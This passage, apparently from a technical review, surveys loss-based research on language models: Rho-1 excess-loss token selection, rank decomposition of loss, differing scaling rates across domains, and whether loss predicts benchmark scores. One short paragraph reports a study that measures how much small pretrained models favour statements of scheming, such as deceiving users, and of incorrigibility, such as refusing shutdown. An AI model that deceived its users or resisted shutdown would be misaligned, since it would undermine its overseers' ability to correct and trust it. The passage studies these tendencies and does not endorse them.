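This corrects a weakness in the method of Xia and colleagues, who described every token with a flat curve as already learned. Lin and colleagues think the tokens with high loss throughout are probably unpredictable. Many of the tokens whose loss fluctuated most came from gibberish, timetables and lists of references, which supports their view. But a flat, high loss could also mean that the model had not yet learned the relevant fact, or that an unlikely token happened to follow.

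Rho-1 therefore does not select tokens by their loss alone. It uses the *excess loss*, the loss of the model in training minus the loss of a reference model on the same token:

excess loss = loss of the model − loss of the reference

Suppose the losses of the two models are 6.0 and 5.9 on a token from a random serial number, 0.1 and 0.05 on a comma, and 3.0 and 1.0 on a step in a calculation. The excess losses are 0.1, 0.05 and 2.0, so the calculation step ranks first, even though the serial number has the highest loss. The model being trained still reads the whole text, but it learns only from the tokens with the highest excess loss in each batch. Lin and colleagues kept the top 60% of tokens for TinyLlama and 70% for Mistral.

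Each reference model is a copy of the same starting model, trained on 500 million tokens of high-quality mathematical text, some of it generated by GPT models. The table compares Rho-1 with ordinary training on the same web pages. GSM8K contains school word problems, and MATH contains competition problems.

| Starting model | Training | GSM8K | MATH | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
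| TinyLlama | Ordinary | 6.4% | 2.4% | 21.6% |
| TinyLlama | Rho-1 | 29.8% | 14.0% | 38.1% |
| Mistral | Ordinary | 42.9% | 22.2% | 55.8% |
| Mistral | Rho-1 | 66.9% | 31.0% | 66.2% |

On GSM8K and MATH, Rho-1 matched the accuracy of ordinary training with a fifth to a tenth of the tokens. When used to train TinyLlama on 80 billion tokens of general text, code and mathematics, it raised the model's average score on 15 varied tests, including GSM8K and MATH, by 6.8 percentage points.

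### Where the gains come from

These gains are not good evidence that ordinary training wastes most of its effort on irreducible entropy. The reference model was trained on curated mathematics, so a token could have high excess loss because it resembled that material. Lin and colleagues intended this and describe the selected tokens as matching a desired distribution.

Their own experiments suggest that the curated text mattered more than removing noise. In one, they trained the reference model on the same web pages as the main model and dropped tokens on which the reference model had high loss or high uncertainty. With the best settings, TinyLlama's average on six of the mathematics tests rose by 3.3 points, compared with 22.6 points when the reference model was trained on curated text. The selection rules also differed, so the comparison is not exact.

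Training only on tokens with positive excess loss pulls the model towards the reference, which helps only if the reference is closer to what the developers want. Suppose the reference gives each value of the random digit a probability of 0.1, while the model gives 7 a probability of 0.376. The excess loss is 0.37 when another digit follows and −1.32 when 7 follows, so training would skip the sevens and lower the model's probability for 7. Once that probability fell below 0.1, the sevens would have positive excess loss, and training would raise it again. In Rho-1, the loss on the unselected tokens rose significantly.

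A reference model can be useful even if it estimates the floor poorly. Lin and colleagues used a model with 1.1 billion parameters to select training tokens for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Llama 2 then had an average mathematics score of 44.4%, compared with 43.5% after ordinary training. The gain is small, and they did not test whether the method works for models with more than 7 billion parameters.

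Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *ESLM*, independently compared Rho-1 with ordinary training and found no benefit when training small GPT-2 models from scratch on general text. At 124 million parameters, the average score on nine tests was 38.53% with Rho-1 and 38.52% with ordinary training. Bal and colleagues were testing Rho-1 as a rival to their own method, and neither the training text nor the tests focused on mathematics, so this does not contradict the original results. It suggests that the large gains depend on having a narrow target and a reference model trained for it.

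ESLM needs no reference model. It selects the tokens with the highest loss or the most uncertain predictions, which should include many that are unpredictable. It still reached the target validation loss with up to 22.5% less computation than ordinary training in a model with 350 million parameters. In the smallest model, its best average test score was 39.4%, but the gain was less than a point and could be sampling error. Training also took 10 to 12 hours, compared with 5.3 for ordinary training, because current chips handle irregular selections of tokens inefficiently. Rho-1 took nearly twice as long as ESLM.

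Other researchers have extended the idea to fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a particular task. *ssToken* (2025) reports that selecting tokens with a reference model has improved results there substantially compared with training on every token. Developers usually have a clear target in fine-tuning, as they did in the mathematics experiments.

### Splitting the loss by rank

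Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, divide the loss in a way that does not require the true probabilities. For each token in a text, they count how many other tokens the model considered more likely than the correct one. This count, e, is 0 if the correct token came first. Let p_e be the share of tokens with count e, and Q_e the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct token in those cases. C is the sum of all the Q_e, and q_e = Q_e/C. The average loss is then exactly

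L = −Σ p_e·ln p_e + Σ p_e·ln(p_e/q_e) − ln C

Yan and colleagues call the first sum *Error-Entropy*. It is low when the correct token nearly always has the same rank, which in a trained model is first. The second sum, *Self-Alignment*, measures how far the model's probabilities for each rank differ from how often the correct token has that rank. The last term, ln C, is *Confidence*, and a higher value lowers the loss.

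They calculated all three for 32 models from the GPT, OPT, Pythia, Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. The models have about 1 million to 70 billion parameters, not counting the parameters that encode the vocabulary. The texts were 1,000 samples each from Wikipedia, the web collection C4 and GitHub code. The table shows how well a power law in model size fits each quantity across all the models, measured by R².

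| Text | Total loss | Error-Entropy | Self-Alignment | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| C4 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| GitHub | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.02 |

Only Error-Entropy consistently followed a power law. Its fit was only slightly better than that of the total loss, and within the Pythia and GPT-2 families the total loss fitted slightly better on C4. Error-Entropy made up nearly 90% of the loss in small models and less in large ones. Yan and colleagues argue that the loss of very large models falls more slowly than a power law predicts because the parts that do not improve with size become a larger share of the total.

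An irreducible floor would also make the loss fall more slowly, and the study does not rule this out. Its power laws have no constant term, so it never compares Error-Entropy with a curve like the one Hoffmann and colleagues fitted. The models also came from different developers and were trained on different data, which adds scatter to any curve based on size alone.

Despite its name, Error-Entropy differs from the irreducible entropy. If half the tokens in a text are certain and half are random digits, the text's entropy is half of a random digit's 2.30 nats, or 1.15 nats per token, and a model with essentially perfect predictions has the same loss. The model ranks the correct token first 55% of the time and in each of the next nine places 5% of the time, if tiny differences between the digits' probabilities settle their order. This gives an Error-Entropy of 1.68 nats, a Self-Alignment of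 0.01 and a Confidence of 0.54. Error-Entropy is larger than the loss because it combines the ranks from all contexts, and so leaves out the model's ability to distinguish certain tokens from random ones.

No model could reduce the loss on this text, yet its Error-Entropy is well above zero. Error-Entropy on real text must therefore also level off above zero, unless every token is predictable. The power law that Yan and colleagues found describes models up to 70 billion parameters and gives no estimate of that level.

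## Do different kinds of text improve at different rates?

The loss on code, web pages, academic papers and regional varieties of English falls at different speeds as models grow. It is less clear how much of the difference comes from the text itself. Training text usually mixes many such *domains*, and the aggregate loss averages over them. The average loss on one domain is much less noisy than the loss on a single token, so researchers can compare the shapes of different domains' loss curves.

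### What can differ between two curves

*Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (2026) fits the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, E + A/N^α + B/D^β, separately to each evaluation domain.

Two domains can therefore differ in their starting level (which depends mostly on A and B), their exponents α and β, and their floor E. Only the exponents determine how quickly the reducible loss shrinks.

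A difference in loss floors can easily look like a difference in exponents. Suppose two domains have the same reducible loss, 2·x^(−0.2) nats, where x is training compute relative to the smallest model, but one has a floor of 0.5 nats and the other a floor of 2 nats.

| Relative compute, x | Loss with the low floor | Loss with the high floor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 4.00 | 1.60 |
| 10 | 1.76 | 3.26 | 1.85 |
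| 100 | 1.30 | 2.80 | 2.16 |

Fitting a power law without a floor to the two ends of this range would give an exponent of 0.143 for the low-floor domain and 0.078 for the other. The low-floor domain would seem to improve almost twice as fast, although scaling reduced the loss by the same 1.2 nats in both.

Errors of this size occur with real models. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports a compute exponent of 0.067 when the fit has no floor and 0.120 when it has one. Barkeshli and colleagues refitted the losses of six Pythia models and found that leaving out the floor changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two.

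### Text that splits into tokens differently

The starting levels are hard to compare for another reason. A tokenizer may cover a page of English with long tokens and a page of code with short ones, and a model usually has a lower loss per token when each token carries less of the text. Suppose two passages are each 1,000 bytes long:

| | Prose | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 250 | 400 |
| Loss per token | 2.0 nats | 1.5 nats |
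| Total loss | 500 nats | 600 nats |
| Bits per byte | 0.72 | 0.87 |

Per token, the model predicts the code better. But over the whole passage it predicts the prose better. The last row divides the total loss by the number of bytes and converts it to bits:

bits per byte = total loss in nats / (bytes × ln 2)

For a given text and tokenizer, the average number of bytes per token is fixed, so converting loss per token to loss per byte multiplies a domain's whole loss curve by a constant. This changes the curve's level but not its exponent. Comparing how fast two domains improve is therefore safer than comparing how well a model predicts them, as long as researchers compare proportional changes rather than absolute changes in nats.

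Domains still differ in difficulty when loss is measured in bits per byte. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) measured perplexity on three fringe internet forums and found that it depended closely on document length. Short posts on the social network Gab had higher perplexity than long threads from 4chan, mostly because the long threads gave the model more context rather than because of what people wrote.

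### How a mixture hides its slower part

Suppose an evaluation text has two halves, and the loss on each follows a power law with no floor. The loss is 4·x^(−0.2) on the half that improves faster and 2·x^(−0.05) on the other. A developer measures the mean loss at x = 1, 10 and 100, then draws a single power law through the first and last points.

| Relative compute, x | Quick half | Slow half | Mean | Single power law |
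|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 2.52 | 1.78 | 2.15 | 2.18 |
| 100 | 1.59 | 1.59 | 1.59 | 1.59 |
| 10,000 (not measured) | 0.63 | 1.26 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| 1,000,000 (not measured) | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.45 |

Within the measured range, the single power law stays within 1.5% of the true mean, which is less than the variation random starting values can cause. But at a million times the starting compute, the true mean is 40% higher than the extrapolation. The slow half makes up a third of the total loss at the start and four fifths by the last row, so the slope of the mean moves towards that of the slow half.

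Adding a floor to the formula improves the fit but makes the result easier to misinterpret. The curve 0.48 + 2.52·x^(−0.178) passes through all three measured points. All of the loss is reducible, but the floor could lead a developer to conclude that 0.48 nats of it are not.

### Perplexity on hundreds of domains

Researchers have reported losses by domain for years, but usually for a few broad categories, such as the 22 in the Pile. Paloma extended this to 546 domains of English and code, including individual online forums, academic fields and programming languages. Magnusson and colleagues trained six billion-parameter models, each on about 150 billion tokens from a different collection. To keep the comparison fair, they gave all six the same tokenizer and removed training documents that overlapped with the test text, except for code.

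They measured improvement as the fall in the logarithm of the loss for every tenfold increase in training tokens, over a range of about 20 billion to 150 billion tokens. In the median case, the most improved domain improved 1.57 times as fast as the least improved. When they compared three finished Pythia models of different sizes, the factor was 2.02. The larger Pythia models did better on every domain.

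More training sometimes made models worse. Models trained on C4 and mC4, two collections of filtered web pages, got worse on 65 and 43 domains respectively. For the other four models, this happened in only six cases. For example, one model got worse on text about dating and sexuality, possibly because filters had removed pages with the relevant words from its training data.

The C4 model also had a perplexity of 391,171 on papers from one collection and 14 on academic text from another. The first figure is equivalent to a loss of 12.9 nats, which is worse than guessing uniformly at random from the vocabulary. Those papers contained a lot of LaTeX typesetting code. So a domain label such as "academic text" can cover very different kinds of tokens, and a model's loss may depend more on formatting than on subject.

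Magnusson and colleagues note that a domain can improve slowly because its perplexity is already low. One of the least improved domains, a set of mathematics exercises, already had a lower perplexity than the most improved domain it was compared with. Their measure of improvement also doesn't subtract a floor, and in the example with two floors, the ratio was 1.83 even though reducible loss fell at the same rate in both cases. The factors of 1.57 and 2.02 therefore don't show that the exponents differ.

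They also found that the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model had a lower average loss than the 7-billion-parameter model on some vocabulary entries, even though the larger model had a lower perplexity on every domain. The share of such entries ranged from 8.5% on one set of web pages to 32.1% on a collection of tweets. Many of these entries were rare, so noise explains part of this result. Noise is a less likely explanation for the pronoun "I", which the smaller model predicted better over 14,703 occurrences in another collection.

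Paloma is still in use. Michaelov and colleagues used seven of its sources to compare their models in bits per byte.

### Relative scaling laws

Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, fitted the gap between two domains directly. They divide the loss on the domain of interest by the loss on a baseline domain. If each loss is a power law in compute F, the ratio is one too:

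G(F) = L_domain(F) / L_baseline(F) = γ·F^(Δβ)

Here γ is the initial disparity, and Δβ is the baseline's exponent minus the domain's. If the domain starts with the higher loss, the gap narrows when Δβ is negative and widens when it is positive. They interpret a slope only if it differs significantly from zero at the 5% level.

They trained 255 models, 85 on each of three collections: CommonPile (openly licensed text), DCLM (filtered web text), and Nemotron-CC (web text plus machine-written paraphrases). Training budgets ranged from 10^18 to 10^20 operations, with the largest roughly enough to train a one-billion-parameter model on 17 billion tokens. For each budget, they used the combination of model size and amount of data that gave the lowest loss.

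**Academic subjects.** The gaps closed on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with questions from many fields. The baseline was science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM).

| Training data | Subjects | Gap to STEM at 10^18 | Gap to STEM at 10^20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonPile | Humanities | 29% | Within 5% |
| CommonPile | Social sciences | 16% | Within 5% |
| DCLM | Humanities | 21% | 12% |
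| DCLM | Social sciences | 8% | 2% |
| Nemotron-CC | Humanities | 21% | 4% |
| Nemotron-CC | Social sciences | 9% | None |

With Nemotron-CC, the loss fell from 2.45 to 1.56 on STEM and from 3.16 to about 1.61 on the humanities. These figures give exponents of 0.098 and 0.146, so Δβ is about −0.048. If the formula kept holding, the loss on the humanities would fall below the loss on STEM at around 2 × 10^20 operations. The ratio of the two losses would then keep moving away from 1, because a ratio that follows a power law can't settle there. If each domain's loss has a floor, the ratio would settle at the ratio of the two floors, which Held and colleagues did not estimate.

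The convergence may not be due entirely to knowledge of the subjects. The prompt lists the possible answers, so a model can lower its loss by learning to copy one of them, even if its choice is no better than chance.

**Regional Englishes.** As compute increased, loss fell for every variety of English tested, but some gaps with US English narrowed and others widened. Held and colleagues used the written part of the International Corpus of English, which samples each country's English in the same way. For every tenfold increase in compute, loss relative to US English fell by 0.3 to 0.5% for Canadian English and hardly changed for Singaporean English. It rose by 0.5 to 0.9% for Sri Lankan English and by 0.3 to 0.8% for Nigerian English.

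These shifts are small, but they can change the order. Among models trained on DCLM, the curves for Canada and Sri Lanka crossed at about 3 × 10^19 operations. If Nigerian English kept falling behind by 0.8% with each tenfold increase in compute, it would be about 5% further behind after a millionfold increase.

Models improved faster on varieties of English with more speakers online, with a correlation of 0.82 to 0.84 across ten varieties. Each tenfold increase in the number of speakers was associated with a slope 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points better. The number of speakers online is a proxy for the amount of each variety in the training data, which the researchers did not measure.

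**AI-risk questions.** The third case study uses statements written by a language model to test for worrying tendencies, such as wanting more power or resisting shutdown. Held and colleagues measured the average probability that a model gave to the answer matching the tendency. This probability rose with compute at similar rates for statements about self-improvement, influence and self-replication. It did not rise consistently for scheming (such as deceiving a user) or incorrigibility (such as refusing to be switched off), so the gap between these two and self-improvement widened. The table gives the change in percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute.

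| | CommonPile | DCLM | Nemotron-CC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming | 0.00 | −0.06 | +0.02 |
| Incorrigibility | −0.03 | −0.29 | −0.39 |

These changes are tiny, and the models are small and were only pretrained. The results describe which written statements such a model assigns high probability to. They are weak evidence about how a much larger model would act, particularly one trained to follow instructions.

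### Size, data and the relation between losses

Held and colleagues also varied model size and training data separately for the regional Englishes. Increasing model size changed the gaps, but training a 40-million-parameter model on more data barely changed them.

This seems to conflict with Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, who plotted models' losses on one text against their losses on another. Using more than 6,000 checkpoints, they found that the points followed a shifted power law:

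L_y ≈ K·(L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

E_x and E_y are the irreducible losses on the two texts. If both reducible losses are power laws in compute, κ is the exponent for y divided by the exponent for x, so κ = 1 would mean they shrink at the same rate. Changing the training data moved the curve a lot, and changing the tokenizer moved it moderately. Switching from a transformer to Mamba made little difference, and model size made almost none. If this is right, a model's loss on one text largely determines its loss on another, whether the loss was lowered by adding parameters or data.

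Both results could be right. The regional gaps shift by less than 1% per tenfold increase in compute, and a shift that small would be almost invisible on a plot of one loss against another.

### Programming languages

In open experiments with code, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) did fit a loss floor. For *Scaling Laws for Code*, they trained 420 models, 60 on each of seven programming languages, with 0.1 to 3.1 billion parameters and 2 to 64 billion training tokens. Each model trained on only one language, so the languages did not have to share a model's capacity. Python had the largest exponents for both parameters and data, and Rust's were notably smaller. From lowest floor to highest, the languages were C#, Java and Rust (about equal), Go, TypeScript, JavaScript and Python.

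Yang and colleagues attribute this to the strictness of Rust and C#, which force programmers to declare types and follow rigid rules. They argue that this makes the code predictable and quick to learn, while Python leaves more room for personal style. That is plausible, but a fitting error could also produce Python's high floor and large exponents, because the more loss a fit assigns to the floor, the steeper the rest of the curve looks. The order of the floors may also depend partly on how the tokenizer splits each language, if the losses are averages per token.

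Another paper with the same main title, *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025), found that increasing model size helped more on code than on ordinary language. Its researchers had expected the loss on code to level off sooner, because it was generally lower. Low loss in a domain is therefore not a sign that larger models have little left to gain there.

### How training data changes the curve

*How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Ardalani, Kang and colleagues, 2026) kept the evaluation texts fixed and changed the training data. Its QualityPajama suite has 23 datasets made from the same web crawl. Fourteen come from filters, such as removing duplicates, and nine involve text that a language model rewrote. The researchers trained over 2,000 models, with 100 million to 8 billion parameters, and fitted a separate formula for each combination of training data and evaluation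 domain.

The filters changed the exponents as well as the levels. The last two columns show how much a tenfold increase would reduce each term in the formula.

| Training data | α (parameters) | β (data) | Removed by 10 times the parameters | Removed by 10 times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting web text | 0.351 | 0.254 | 55% | 44% |
| Offensive pages removed | 0.434 | 0.198 | 63% | 37% |
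| Garbled text also removed | 0.410 | 0.195 | 61% | 36% |
| Exact duplicates also removed | 0.350 | 0.209 | 55% | 38% |

Removing offensive pages made additional parameters more useful and additional data less useful. Because the loss curves for different datasets have different slopes, they cross, and a dataset that gives the lowest loss for small models can be worse than another for large ones.

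Some of this could be an artefact of the fitting. Across the filtered datasets, A rose with α (correlation 0.88) and B rose with β (0.96). A larger coefficient with a larger exponent can give nearly the same curve over the measured range, so noise can shift both in the same direction.

The floors were even less reliable. In a further analysis of 299 combinations of training and evaluation text, the fitted floor fell to almost zero in 59% of cases. This happened in over 90% of cases for code, foreign languages and academic papers, but in at most 23% for general text such as books and web pages. The models' training data contained little of the technical text, where Ardalani and colleagues expect a high floor:

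E ≈ entropy of the evaluation text + divergence of the training text from it

On this view, a domain's floor includes loss that a model could remove if developers trained it on different data.

The researchers then added a penalty that pulls each floor towards an estimate based on word frequencies. The share of near-zero floors fell to 3.3%, and the differences between filters remained. This is good evidence that training data can change the exponents. The evidence about differences between evaluation domains is weaker, because the estimated floor depends on a constant, 0.05, that the researchers chose to match typical losses.

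### Do the differences come from the domain itself?

A domain could improve slowly just because it contains many rare tokens. In most text, a token's frequency falls roughly as a power of its rank, and some theories link the exponent of this *Zipf's law* to the exponent of the loss. Ardalani and colleagues tested for this link across their filtered training sets. The Zipf exponent had a correlation of −0.37 with α, which could easily be chance in so few datasets, and −0.005 with β. Two of the datasets had almost identical Zipf exponents, 1.3938 and 1.3943, but tenfold more data would remove 42% of the data term for one and only 34% for the other.

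Token frequencies alone therefore don't explain how fast the loss falls. This does not rule out the quantization model, which is about how often predictions use a skill, or the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues. Their theory predicts different exponents for children's stories and Wikipedia, which is among the few reasons to expect domains to differ even after subtracting a floor.

The results of Wang and colleagues suggest otherwise, because the kinds of text differed mainly in when their loss dropped. Domains might then differ only because they contain different proportions of tokens whose loss drops early or late.

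Nobody seems to have tested this directly. Researchers could match tokens from code, fiction and web text that are equally frequent in the training data and need equally long contexts, then compare how their average losses fall with scale. If the curves still differed, the next explanation to check would be that the domains have different irreducible losses. That would require either a much stronger reference model, which might predict some domains better than others, or artificial domains whose entropy the researchers chose.

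## Can loss on selected tokens predict what a model can do?

People usually want to know whether a language model can answer a question or write a working program, which the loss does not measure directly. Predicting an ability from scale takes several steps. More compute lowers the loss on ordinary text. As that loss falls, the model usually assigns a higher probability to the correct answer to a question. Whether it gets the question right depends on that probability, and often on the probabilities of the wrong answers too. The prediction can fail at any of these steps, so researchers have tried measuring the loss only on tokens more closely related to the ability they care about.

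### From token loss to a whole answer

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, and a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.8 once it has written the ones before. It writes the whole answer correctly with a probability of 0.8^10, or 0.11. If the probability of each token rises to 0.95, the whole answer has a probability of 0.60. The loss per token falls only from 0.22 to 0.05 nats. For an answer of m tokens with a mean loss of L,

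probability of the whole answer = e^(−m·L)

The table follows a ten-token answer whose loss halves with every tenfold increase in compute.

| Relative compute | Loss per token | Probability of each token | Probability of the whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.0003 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.61 |

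The loss follows a power law throughout. But on a test of 100 such questions, the smallest model would probably get none right, and the ability would seem to appear around the third model. If the answers were 100 tokens long, even the largest model would succeed less than 1% of the time.

The mean loss is enough to calculate the success rate only if all the questions are equally hard. If half of them have a loss of 0 and the other half a loss of 0.4 nats per token, the mean is 0.2, as in the third row, but the model gets 51% of the answers right instead of 14%.

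The calculation also assumes that the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. Many tests instead make it write the most likely token every time. A token with a probability of 0.8 is always the most likely one, so the model would get the answer right whether each correct token had a probability of 0.8 or 0.95. If nine of the tokens were certain and the tenth had a probability of 0.11, the mean loss would still be 0.22 nats, but the model would probably fail, because some other token is likely to have a higher probability than the tenth.

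### Average loss and average scores

The simplest approach is to relate test scores to the mean loss on general text. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three public collections of text. They measured each model's loss L on the web collection C4 and its average error rate on 17 tasks, and fitted

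error rate = ε − k·e^(−γ·L)

Here ε is the error rate of a very weak model, k sets how far the error rate falls, and γ sets how quickly it falls. The ten-token answer is the special case where ε and k are 1 and γ is 10.

They fitted this curve to six small models and used it to predict the scores of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, which took about 20 times as much compute to train as the six together. The table shows the difference between the predicted and actual error rates, as a percentage of the actual rates. ARC-Easy and OpenBookQA contain science questions. In LAMBADA, the model has to predict the last word of a passage, and in HellaSwag it has to choose the most plausible ending to a description.

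| Training data | Average of 17 tasks | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14% | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.94% | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% |

If a model's true error rate were 30%, a prediction off by 82% would be about 5% or 55%, which would be useless. The average is much easier to predict because errors in opposite directions cancel. The 0.05% figure is also partly luck, since the same prediction was off by 10.64% when Gadre and colleagues left the largest of the six models out of the fit.

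The 17 tasks are those from a list of 46 on which at least one model of about 154 million parameters had scored 10 percentage points above chance. This is a sensible way to avoid noise, but it leaves out tasks that small models can't do at all, which are the hardest to predict.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined all 46 tasks. Scores on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the rest, scores got worse, changed direction, fluctuated, jumped or had no trend. The 39% figure comes from one set of fairly small models. Some of the tasks without a trend may have been too hard for these models, and larger ones might show a trend on some of them.

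A bigger problem for this approach is that the choice of validation text can reverse a comparison between models. Lourie and colleagues used CoQA, a test of questions about a passage, to compare models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama. Among models with equal loss on C4, those trained on RedPajama scored higher, but among models with equal loss on a collection of 100 programming languages, those trained on C4 scored higher. A likely reason is that C4 is filtered English web text with little code, so a model trained on it has to be quite good at English before its loss on code matches that of a model trained on RedPajama.

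This is consistent with the finding that OPT models with equal perplexity have similar scores, because all the OPT models had the same training data. But it means a developer can't choose between two training datasets just by comparing loss on one validation text.

Trends also depend on the experimental setup. Ten of the 46 tasks also appear in a second study, and Lourie and colleagues show three whose trends differ between the two. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in one study and improved cleanly in the other, which used a different number of answer choices. BoolQ showed no trend in the second study because the models in that study covered too narrow a range of losses.

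### Loss on the correct answer

Researchers can avoid having to choose a validation text by measuring the loss on the test answers themselves. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, did this for multiple-choice questions. A *model ladder* is a set of small models of increasing size, trained on different amounts of data. The researchers made each prediction in two steps:

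- They fitted the loss on the correct answer to the number of parameters and training tokens, with the same kind of formula that Hoffmann and colleagues used for average loss.
- They fitted an S-shaped curve from that loss to accuracy. The curve starts near chance and levels off at a maximum.

The whole ladder took about 1% of the compute of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models whose scores it was used to predict. The predictions were within 2 percentage points of the actual accuracy on four tasks, and the average error across all the tasks was about 4 points.

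Another option is to keep the validation text but give some of its tokens more weight. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) introduces a method for learning those weights. A model with 1.8 billion parameters reads the text and gives each token a weight. The researchers train its last layer so that the weighted loss predicts the score on a particular task. The table gives the typical error on test models in percentage points, calculated from the mean squared errors in the paper. BBH is a set of hard tasks from BIG-Bench.

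| Task | Learned weights | All tokens equally | Correct answer's tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3.8 | 15.5 | 18.2 |
| BBH | 4.8 | 24.1 | 28.8 |
| GSM8K | 7.9 | 27.3 | 31.4 |
| HellaSwag | 6.7 | 5.6 | 18.2 |

The learned weights improved the prediction a lot on three tasks and made it slightly worse on HellaSwag. Surprisingly, the loss on the correct answer gave the worst predictions on all four. Its errors are several times larger than those in the model ladder study, so measuring loss on the right tokens does not guarantee a good prediction. Accuracy probably also depends on whether the models have similar designs and training data, as the models in a ladder do.

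### The probability of wrong answers

On most multiple-choice questions, whether a model answers correctly depends on how it divides probability among the wrong answers, which the loss on the correct answer doesn't measure. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that assigns a probability of 0.4 to the correct one of four answers. If the model splits the remaining 0.6 evenly, each wrong answer gets 0.2 and the model is right. If it puts all 0.6 on one wrong answer, the model is wrong. The loss on the correct answer is 0.92 nats in both cases.

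Scale can therefore lower a model's loss on the correct answer and still cause it to choose a wrong one. The probabilities in this invented example are small because the model also assigns probability to many continuations that are not among the choices.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Probability of the most likely wrong answer | 0.01 | 0.08 |
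| Loss on the correct answer | 3.91 | 3.00 |
| Result | Right | Wrong |

Schaeffer and colleagues tested five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they measured how strongly the models' scores correlated with training compute at each step of the calculation from loss to accuracy. On the science test ARC Challenge, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute on about 90% of questions. When they divided the probability of the correct answer by the total probability of all the available choices, the share of questions above 0.75 fell to 40%. Converting the result to accuracy lowered the correlations again.

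The probabilities of right and wrong answers both tended to rise as compute increased. This makes sense if a model first learns what kind of answer fits a question, such as a year or a city, and only later learns which one is correct. But for any given probability of the correct answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest predicting the probability of each wrong answer separately for each question, but did not test this.

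They also argue that averaging over questions doesn't cancel out these variations. If probability moves from one wrong answer to another, the effect on accuracy depends on whether either was close to beating the correct answer. But an effect that doesn't cancel out can still change smoothly with scale, and the average score would then be predictable even though most single questions are not.

### Predicting scores without the loss

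Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found that average scores on many popular benchmarks are smooth in this way. They ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and fitted accuracy directly to training compute C. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. With Q for the rescaled accuracy, their formula is

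−ln Q = A / C^α

The ten-token answer follows this formula exactly. In that table, −ln Q is 8, 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, so it halves with every tenfold increase in compute, while Q rises along an S-shaped curve. A real benchmark mixes questions of different lengths and difficulties, so it need not follow the formula, and Krajewski and colleagues don't explain why it does.

They fitted the formula to smaller training runs and tested it on runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The mean relative error was about 2%, compared with 6 to 7% for two-step methods, which first predict the loss on the correct answer and then convert it to accuracy. The two-step fits matched some of the smaller runs better but extrapolated worse. The researchers attribute this to errors in the predicted loss that grow in the second step. Across tasks, the absolute error ranged from 0.5 percentage points on the science test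 SciQ to 5.6 points on the word problems in GSM8K.

The direct method also works for tests where it is unclear which answer's loss to measure. For example, a model can solve a programming problem with a program quite unlike the one in the answer key. Krajewski and colleagues recount that OpenAI made a similar forecast for GPT-4, predicting the mean logarithm of its pass rate on programming problems from models trained with a thousandth of the compute.

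This seems to contradict Bhagia and colleagues, whose attempt to predict accuracy in one step was off by more than 30 points. But the two studies used different formulas and extrapolated over very different distances:

| Study | Predicts scores from | Increase in compute | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gadre and colleagues | Loss on web text | About 20 times | Under 3% of the average error rate, up to 82% on single tasks |
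| Bhagia and colleagues | Loss on correct answers | About 100 times | About 4 points |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Compute | Up to 6.7 times | About 2 points |

Krajewski and colleagues also fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, so it can predict how an ability will grow once it has appeared, but not when it will appear. The formula also depends on the training data. When they trained the models on C4 alone, scores on general knowledge still improved predictably, but scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance.

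Token probabilities and earlier accuracy can together predict a model's later task accuracy better than average loss does. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* trained a small neural network to predict accuracy over the rest of a training run. The network's inputs were the accuracy at checkpoints in the first 20% of the run and the probabilities that the model gave to 256,000 tokens of ordinary text. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 points for an S-shaped curve fitted to average loss, even though the curve used the true future loss.

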